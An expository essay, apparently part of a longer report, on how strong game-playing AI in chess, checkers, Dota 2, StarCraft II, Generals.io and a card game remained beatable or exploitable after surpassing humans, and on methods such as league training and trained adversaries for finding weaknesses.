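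A player in a bad position can exploit the same limitation by building a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the opponent can't break through despite having more material. An evaluation function that mainly counts material will keep rating the opponent as winning. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so a program would have to look 100 moves ahead, counting both players' moves, to find that draw by search alone. It may therefore allow a fortress it could have prevented, because it rates the drawn position as a win.

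Kramnik won the second and third games against Deep Fritz in 2002 by playing conservatively for long-term advantages that its search could not detect. He blundered and lost the fifth game. In the sixth he abandoned this approach and gave up a piece to attack, which is risky against a program that defends accurately. Deep Fritz found the defence and Kramnik resigned, but later analysis suggests that he could still have drawn.

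Kramnik tried a similar approach against Deep Fritz in 2006. He drew the first game, though some commentators thought he had missed a win. In the second he overlooked a threat of checkmate on the next move and lost from an even position. After three more draws he needed a win to level the match, so he played more aggressively and lost badly. Deep Fritz may still have had weaknesses that a person could find, but Kramnik could no longer exploit them over a whole match.

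A person also needs time to plan that far ahead. In 1998 the program Rebel 10 beat Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, by 5–3. Rebel won the six faster games 4½–1½, but Anand won the two at normal tournament speed 1½–½.

### What closed the gap

Faster hardware let programs search further ahead, but it accounts for only part of the progress. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second in 1997. Deep Fritz examined about eight million when it beat Kramnik in 2006. In 2009 a program on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with results as good as a world champion's, while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second.

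These programs needed to examine fewer positions because they were better at choosing which lines of play to follow and at judging the resulting positions. Searching forcing lines more deeply helps a program find distant tactics, but it helps less in closed positions, where there may be no forcing line to follow. In an experiment described in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, computing power accounted for 30–50% of the improvement in chess programs and better algorithms for the rest, though this result may hold only for fast games.

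Endgame tables removed the horizon in positions with few pieces. By 2006, tables of exact results were widely available for chess positions with up to six pieces, including the kings. A program that uses the tables doesn't need to search in these positions and can't make a mistake.

Neural networks evaluated positions that neither search nor tables could settle. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its network estimated each side's chances and suggested promising moves, which a search then explored. A network can learn that a blocked position favours one side without following the plan to its end, which is roughly what Tinsley did from experience. But its estimate can be wrong, unlike the result in an endgame table.

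### Measuring the time from beginner to champion

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, has estimated how long programs took to go from beginner level to better than any human. The table gives the definitions of these levels from its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), its page on checkers, and Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020).

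| Game | Beginner level | Superhuman level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Samuel's program, about 1956 and no later than 1961 | Chinook takes Tinsley's title, 1994 | About 38, at least 33 |
| Chess | A program with a rating of about 800, 1957 | Rybka's rating passes the highest human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Informed guesses about early programs, before 1987 | AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player, 2017 | More than 30 |

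In StarCraft, a real-time strategy game, AI Impacts (2020) puts the time from beginner to high professional level at about twenty years.

The dates are rough. The chess page's starting point comes from a graph with no stated source, and the checkers data are somewhat unreliable, according to the page that reports them. Chinook's title shows only that it was close to Tinsley's level. For chess, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the same Swedish list of computer ratings but puts the year programs passed humans at 2005, with Shredder 9.

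In Go, the date when humans lost their edge depends on an assumption about what match results show about playing strength. AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie in May 2017 did not prove that it was better overall. But a version from that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace reasons that if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would have won more than half. This assumes that strength is a single scale, on which a program can't lose to a much weaker player. The assumption can be wrong. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper beats rock and scissors beats paper, yet rock beats scissors.

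The period when strong players and bots could each beat the other is more relevant to whether strong players can still win than the decades bots took to improve from beginner level. In chess, that period lasted about 17 years, from a computer's first tournament win over a grandmaster in 1988 to Ponomariov's win over a computer in 2005. It was much shorter in checkers. Chinook won its first games against Tinsley in 1992, and Schaeffer and colleagues write that it was much stronger than any human by 1996.

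### Strong play that an exact solver can fault

No solver can check every move of a full chess game, but researchers can test similar programs on smaller games. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp and compared the programs' moves with those of exact solvers. They call play superhuman if it is better than that of humans or strong practical opponents. Perfect play means choosing a best move in every legal position, which is stricter than never losing from the start of the game.

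In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it along with every square below it and to its right. The top-left square is poisoned, and whoever takes it loses. A winning player must always leave a position from which the opponent can't force a win.

The table shows the results for ordinary training and for training that also rewarded the solver's moves. Each program played 60 full games against itself, and the last column covers a few dozen positions reached by random moves.

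| Game and training | Games without an error | Best moves in full games | Best moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, ordinary | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| Connect Four, with solver's moves | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 76.8% |
| Chomp 9 × 10, ordinary | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 50.0% |
| Chomp 9 × 10, with solver's moves | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 100% |
| Chomp 10 × 11, ordinary | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 40.0% |
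| Chomp 10 × 11, with solver's moves | 60 of 60 | 100% | 82.9% |

The Connect Four figures make the program look slightly worse than it was, because the solver counts a slow win as an error when a faster one exists. But many of the errors changed the result with perfect play. In one published game, the first player's opening move turned a winning position into a losing one. The player still won because its opponent, another copy of the program, also made mistakes.

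Such games may help explain why the errors persist. The program learns from the results of its own games, so winning after a bad move reinforces that move. In ordinary Connect Four training, the player to move won from 14% of the positions that the solver rated as lost.

On square Chomp boards, the ordinary program matched the solver on every winning turn of the published games. It found the simple winning method for these boards, which is to take the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, leaving one row and one column of equal length, and then mirror the opponent's moves. No such shortcut works on the rectangular boards, where the program chose a wrong first move in every game.

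The program in the last row of the table made no mistakes in 60 games against itself from the normal start, but chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 random positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that perfect games may never reach such positions, so the program gets little practice in them. These errors don't make it exploitable from the normal start if it never errs there. But 60 games against itself can't establish that it never does, because an opponent could play moves that its copies never tried.

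These programs were small and trained on only 7,000 to 14,000 games each. The study reports no matches against people, so it doesn't show that they were superhuman. Its error rates also don't indicate how often a leading chess engine makes mistakes.

### What the chess record can support

Later chess programs provide more direct evidence that an engine can be out of reach for people and still be far from perfect. When Rybka passed the highest human rating in 2006, it was rated 2902. By July 2020 the best program on the same list was rated 3558. In the Elo system that chess players use, a player rated D points below an opponent should score an average of

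1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game. The difference here is 656, so Rybka would be expected to score about 0.02, or roughly one draw in every 22 games. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play. If so, Rybka could have guaranteed half a point per game by playing perfectly, and it would have been exploitable for at least 0.48 points per game. Ratings this far apart are only a rough guide, but the gap is too large for the conclusion to depend on the exact figure.

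Chess engines were still far from unexploitable in 2006, even though grandmasters could no longer beat them. The same could be true of the engines of 2020. AI Impacts knew of no upper limit on chess performance, and without an exact solution to chess, nobody can say how much better a perfect opponent would do.

The evidence from chess supports the claim that no human now exploits the best programs under normal conditions, but it doesn't show that no opponent could. The Alberta team proved that stronger claim for checkers, about a decade after Chinook had surpassed human players.

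## Dota 2, StarCraft II and Generals.io: what happens when the public can play the bot

Hardly any of the professionals in the famous poker and chess matches could practise freely against the program they were about to face. Real-time strategy games, in which both sides act at once and see only the parts of the map near their own units, provide a better test because bots for three of them have played the public. One of these bots played for two months without any change to the program. Thousands of people can try more strange ideas than four professionals can, and they can tell each other what works.

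### A thousand games against one bot

In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy the Ancient, a building in the other team's base. Each player controls a hero with special abilities. Each base steadily produces weak, computer-controlled fighters called creeps, which march toward the enemy along three lanes guarded by towers. A one-on-one version uses a single lane, and a player wins by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying a tower.

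In August 2017 OpenAI brought a one-on-one Dota 2 bot, trained mainly by playing copies of itself, to The International, the game's annual championship. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes how the team improved the bot during the week. On Monday it beat three current or former professionals, but one of them, Pajkatt, took a game by buying a healing item called a magic wand unusually early. He lured the bot into a fight it looked likely to win, then healed himself. The bot had never faced an early wand in training, so OpenAI added that purchase to the ones it could try there. The bot beat Arteezy, a top player, 10–0 on Wednesday. On Thursday it beat Sumail, a leading one-on-one specialist, 6–0, and he called it unbeatable.

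OpenAI then let people at the event play the bot, and they tried to beat it by any means over more than 1,000 games. The game's publisher, Valve, offered 50 sets of decorative items as prizes for winning, and htxt reports that players had claimed all 50 by the end of the night. Three methods worked:

- **Leading the creeps away.** The player attracted the bot's creeps as they appeared and led them around the map, collecting dozens of them. The bot's tower eventually fell.
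- **Buying speed.** Two cheap items made the player's hero much faster than the bot's at the start. This gave the player a quick first kill, and one more kill won the game.
- **Attacking immediately.** The player killed the bot at the very start by landing three to five damaging spells in quick succession. This took a lot of skill, but several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 managed it. Arteezy's rating was about 10,000.

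Lower-rated players beat a bot that the best professionals could not beat. They made more attempts in total, and since a single win earned a prize, they had a reason to try unusual strategies. The professionals had only a few games each and mostly played normal Dota.

Self-play did remove some weaknesses. On Wednesday the team noticed that the newest version lost a lot of health early in the game. This turned out to be a trick that tempted other copies to attack recklessly, and with more training they learned to counter it. But a bot trained this way practices only against tricks its copies discover, and they had apparently never led dozens of creeps around the map.

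OpenAI thought it could fix the three weaknesses much as it had fixed the wand problem. It moved on to the five-player game instead, and doesn't appear to have published a test of a repaired one-on-one bot.

### OpenAI Five against the internet

OpenAI Five played the full team game with five copies of one neural network, each controlling a hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against older versions. The older versions matter because a program that trains only against its latest version can cycle through strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, it could move from rock to paper and then to scissors, which beats paper but loses to the rock it started with.

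OpenAI Five played a somewhat restricted version of Dota 2. It could handle only 17 of the 117 heroes, and its makers banned items that let a player control several units at once. For some decisions, such as the order in which heroes bought items, it followed hand-written rules that training could not improve.

OpenAI's Dota 2 bot lost to professionals at The International in August 2018. OpenAI said afterwards that the bot needed more training, bug fixes and the removal of its remaining hand-written rules. By the following spring, OpenAI had used eight times as much computing power to train it. The new version won 99.9% of its games against the 2018 version, although the older one had trained on different game rules. On April 13, 2019, the new version beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0. OG had tried to exploit the bots' weaknesses, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands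 of human teams in OpenAI Arena*.

OpenAI then opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days in an event called Arena, which it described as a test of how far the bot "is exploitable or can otherwise be reliably beaten" (OpenAI, 2019). The day after the OG match, the researcher Irpan (2019) predicted that somebody would find "a cheese strategy that the bot has trouble handling". Cheese is players' slang for a trick that wins by surprise.

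OpenAI Five played 3,193 teams in 7,257 competitive games and won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. Those wins include 3,140 games that humans abandoned, some before the fighting started. Without those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

Humans won 42 games. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first win came after 459 games, about six hours into the event. At their overall win rate, humans would have had about a 7% chance of losing the first 458, so the slow start is weak evidence that people got better at beating the bot. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published daily results that would settle the question.

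### The team that won ten in a row

Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that a single team won ten of the 42 games. ONE Esports says the wins came in a row and describes the team's method:

1. The players spread out across the lanes to attack buildings and avoided fighting the bots as a group.
2. They killed the bots' creeps before these reached the human base. Buildings take much less damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the bots had trouble destroying them.
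3. They used invisibility, which the bots handled badly, to escape ambushes and to attack buildings before running away.
4. They bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once the Ancient was exposed, the bots were slow to defend it, and the humans quickly destroyed it.

Ten straight wins are hard to attribute to luck, because a team needs about a 93% chance of winning each game to have an even chance of winning ten in a row. This streak is the best evidence from any of these games that humans found a repeatable way to beat a top bot.

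It is less clear whether other people could copy the method. Players discussed the bot's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord throughout the event, but Berner and colleagues count 29 winning teams, and the other 28 won just 32 games between them. Engadget reports that three more teams each won three in a row, which is inconsistent with these totals unless the two sources count teams differently. The 115 people who beat the bot had an average rating of 6,500, so they were strong players too.

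Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that beat bots written by hand. That seems fair, since the ten-win method required five skilled players to avoid team fights for a whole game. But OpenAI had also asked whether anyone could reliably beat the bot, and one team did. Irpan's prediction was right, though most teams that tried to find a way to do this failed.

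Brockman also conceded that the hand-written parts were "a clear weakness that won't change with training", though he thought the bot could learn to deal with invisibility. After its defeats eight months earlier, OpenAI had planned to remove the last of the hand-written parts.

### AlphaStar's live loss

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other. Each chooses one of three races, which have different units. In January 2019 DeepMind announced that its bot, AlphaStar, had beaten two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. Both faced a different version of AlphaStar in every game, so they couldn't learn one version's habits and exploit them in the next.

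MaNa then won the one live game he played against a new version of AlphaStar, which had to move its view around the map as a person does. He repeatedly flew a few powerful units to the edge of AlphaStar's base in a transport. Each time, AlphaStar brought its army home, and MaNa lifted the units out before it arrived. This kept AlphaStar from attacking him and gave him time to build a stronger army.

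This looks like stronger evidence of a real weakness than Eslami's hunch about Polaris, because viewers could see AlphaStar make the same bad response several times. But MaNa repeated the manoeuvre within a single game and had no chance to try it in another. Having to move its view may also have made the new version weaker overall.

### How league training looks for weaknesses

For its next version of AlphaStar, DeepMind built the search for weaknesses into training. It trained a whole league of programs, or agents, some of which existed only to beat the others. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describe the process, which works roughly like this:

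1. Every agent starts as a network that has learned to imitate human games.
2. The *main agents*, one for each race, are the ones that will eventually play people. They train against themselves and against frozen copies of agents from earlier in training. They meet the copies that beat them most often more frequently than the rest.
3. *Main exploiters* train only against the main agents. They don't need to play StarCraft well in general, only to find something that the main agents handle badly.
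4. *League exploiters* train against all the frozen copies, looking for weaknesses that the whole league shares.
5. When an exploiter wins often enough, or has trained for long enough, a frozen copy of it joins the league. A main exploiter then goes back to the imitation network and starts looking for something new. League exploiters only sometimes start again.
6. The main agents now have to play the frozen exploiter. Because they keep losing to it, they meet it often until they learn a defence. The main agents themselves never start again.

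Suppose a main agent loses 60% of its games to one frozen copy and 10% to another. If the league chooses opponents in proportion to how often they beat the main agent, the main agent will play the first copy six times as often as the second. It would also play more games against a winning trick like MaNa's, provided that an exploiter discovered it.

League training is meant to find a bot's weaknesses before any human does. Libratus's nightly repairs had a similar purpose, but they responded to bets that humans had already made.

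DeepMind tested the idea by training smaller leagues with some of the agents left out. Main agents became stronger when they had both kinds of exploiter to learn from. However, *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes an attempt at league training with less computing power, points out that AlphaStar's exploiters must have become competitive with the main agent within a single round of training, despite starting again from the imitation network. The main agent had been training the whole time. If an exploiter could catch up that fast by concentrating on one opponent, the main agent probably still had weaknesses that were fairly easy to find.

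The method also takes a lot of computing time. When TStarBot-X's researchers gave their exploiters as many training steps as DeepMind had, one round took more than ten days. With shorter rounds, the exploiters could hardly keep up with the main agent and fell further behind as training went on. As with any adversary, an exploiter's failure to win is poor evidence that the main agent has no weakness.

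### AlphaStar on the public ladder

In October 2019 DeepMind reported how the new version had done on Battle.net, StarCraft's official game server, where it played on the same maps and under the same conditions as people. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, it reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players.

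That is an impressive result, but it doesn't place AlphaStar above the best humans. It is also weak evidence of what people could do with repeated access. DeepMind entered AlphaStar anonymously so that opponents would play as they normally did. Those opponents didn't know which account to look for, couldn't ask for a rematch and had no reason to suspect that a trick that worked once would work again. Arena's players knew they were facing a bot and were looking for its weaknesses.

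### Generals.io: two months against the same program

The best record of people playing one unchanged bot comes from Generals.io, a simpler strategy game that runs in a web browser. Players spread their armies across a grid and try to capture the opposing general. Most of the grid is hidden, but a scoreboard shows how much land and how many troops each side has. Several thousand people play the game regularly.

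Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained their bot without a league. It played only against its current self and learned only from wins and losses. The version they released used an average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. They suggest that averaging helps the bot stay able to handle opponents that the newest version no longer meets. By the end of training, the averaged version was rated 32 points higher than the latest one, enough to win about 55% of games between them. Training took seven days on four GPUs, and the bot ran on a laptop.

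From April 8 to June 8, 2026, the bot played ranked one-on-one games on two accounts. It won 946 of 1,147 games, or 82.5%, and one account ranked first in all ten weekly standings. The researchers also followed its games against the two highest-rated humans until September 20. The community regards one of these players, Mithraaaa, as the best of all time.

| Opponent | Bot's record to June 8 | Bot's record after June 8 | Total |
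|---|---|---|---|
| Mithraaaa | 184–65 | 5–2 | 189–67 |
| shimatetsu | 25–17 | 7–1 | 32–18 |

The bot is clearly better than Mithraaaa. The evidence that it is better than shimatetsu is weaker. If the two were equal, the bot would still finish 25–17 or better about one time in seven, so the two-month test alone did not show that it was stronger. With the later games included, that probability falls to about 3%.

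### Did anyone learn to beat it?

Mithraaaa had the best opportunity to learn the bot's habits, because he played it 249 times in two months and the program never changed. If he had found a reliable way to beat it, he should have started winning most of his games. He won 26% during the two months and two of seven afterwards. Shimatetsu's win rate fell from 40% to one in eight games. The later games are too few to measure a trend, but they give no sign that either player had found a reliable method.

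The weekly standings also show that the best humans were not catching up. The bot's lead over the next best player averaged 6.3 rating points in the first three weeks and 18.5 in the last three. Part of that increase may come from the rating system, which gives players more credit as the estimate of their strength becomes more certain.

No less famous player seemed to have found a reliable way to beat the bot either. Of the 24 opponents (21 people and three bots) who played it at least ten times, none had a winning record against it. The closest was a player with nine wins and 12 losses.

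This is stronger evidence than the Dota trial in some ways, since one person played the bot far more often than any team could in four days. But most people on the ladder were probably trying to win normal games, and nobody offered prizes for strange strategies. The matchmaker chose the opponents for rated games, so players couldn't practise an idea against the bot at will, though they could study the replays that the site publishes of every game. Straka and colleagues don't report anyone describing a repeatable method or organising an effort to find one.

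They also report no test with a trained adversary. Such a test would be useful because when Straka and Schmid built an earlier Generals.io bot, they found that training on wins and losses alone produced an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. They therefore added rewards for gaining land and troops, and the resulting bot won 71.9% of its games against the one trained without them. The new bot had much more training and did very well against people without the extra rewards, but it may still be exploitable in the same way.

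### Evenly matched bots, unequal weaknesses

A 2026 experiment used Legends of Code and Magic, a card game that researchers use for competitions between bots. Players take turns playing cards from their decks and keep their hands hidden. The 2022 champion, ByteRL, chooses its moves with a neural network, without searching ahead.

Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, built a bot that uses search. It picks out promising plans for its whole turn, then guesses many possible sets of cards for the opponent. For each guess, it works out a likely reply and estimates who is ahead. It plays the plan with the best average. Rubin calls the method unsound because it lacks the theoretical protection that the best poker programs are designed to have. The search treats each guess as if it were the opponent's actual cards, but in the real game the bot has to choose one plan without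 knowing which guess is right. A search like this could make a bot stronger in ordinary play but easier to exploit.

The two bots were close to equal. The searching bot won 51.35% of 10,000 games in the strictest test, where it had no information about the opponent's deck. The 95% margin of error was about one percentage point, so its lead was barely statistically significant.

Rubin then froze each bot and trained an attacker to beat it. Against ByteRL, the attacker was winning 90% of games within the first 50 of its 250 rounds of training.

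| Frozen bot | Attacker's win rate at the end of training | Highest win rate reached |
|---|---|---|
| ByteRL | 90.1% | 97.0% |
| Search with 16 guesses | 61.9% | 65.0% |
| Search with 64 guesses | 69.3% | 74.5% |

Both players used the same deck and took turns going first, so perfect play would win half the games on average. The final win rates therefore show that ByteRL was exploitable by at least about 40 percentage points, and the search with 16 guesses by at least about 12. Their head-to-head record did not reveal this 28-point difference, just as results between poker bots had not shown which were easier to exploit.

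The comparison is imperfect because the two bots were less evenly matched in the attack tests. There, the searching bot knew which cards were in the opponent's deck, and with that knowledge it won 59.6% of its games against ByteRL. Rubin also trained only one attacker against each version, so chance may explain why 64 guesses did worse than 16. Nobody attacked the exact version that won the 10,000-game test.

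But these details alone can't explain a 40-point weakness in a champion. ByteRL's attacker needed only to play a frozen copy of it repeatedly.

### Weaknesses that nobody went back to test

OpenAI had already decided to retire OpenAI Five as a competitor when it announced Arena, and it stopped training the bot on April 22, 2019, the day after the event ended. By then it had the records a developer would need to fix the bot, covering 42 defeats, ten of them by one team with a consistent method. Nobody found out whether more training would have stopped that team, or how long it would have taken. Brockman may have been right that the bot could learn to handle invisibility, but no later version played against the public.

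After MaNa's win, DeepMind trained a new version of AlphaStar instead of repairing the old one. According to DeepMind (2019), the league started again from agents that had only imitated humans, not from agents trained in earlier experiments. The new AlphaStar was very strong on the ladder, but those results don't show whether it would still have brought its whole army home each time MaNa's transport appeared. There seems to have been no rematch.

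The obvious check for either bot would have been to freeze the final version, invite back the people who had beaten it, and train a new adversary against it from scratch. Neither company appears to have published such a test, and outsiders couldn't run one because they never had a copy of either bot.

Someone could train a bot like the researchers' Generals.io bot, freeze it and test it against an adversary for a small fraction of what OpenAI or DeepMind spent. The training code is public, the original bot took only 672 hours of graphics-processor time to train, and the researchers' simulator can run more than 40 million turns a second on one processor.
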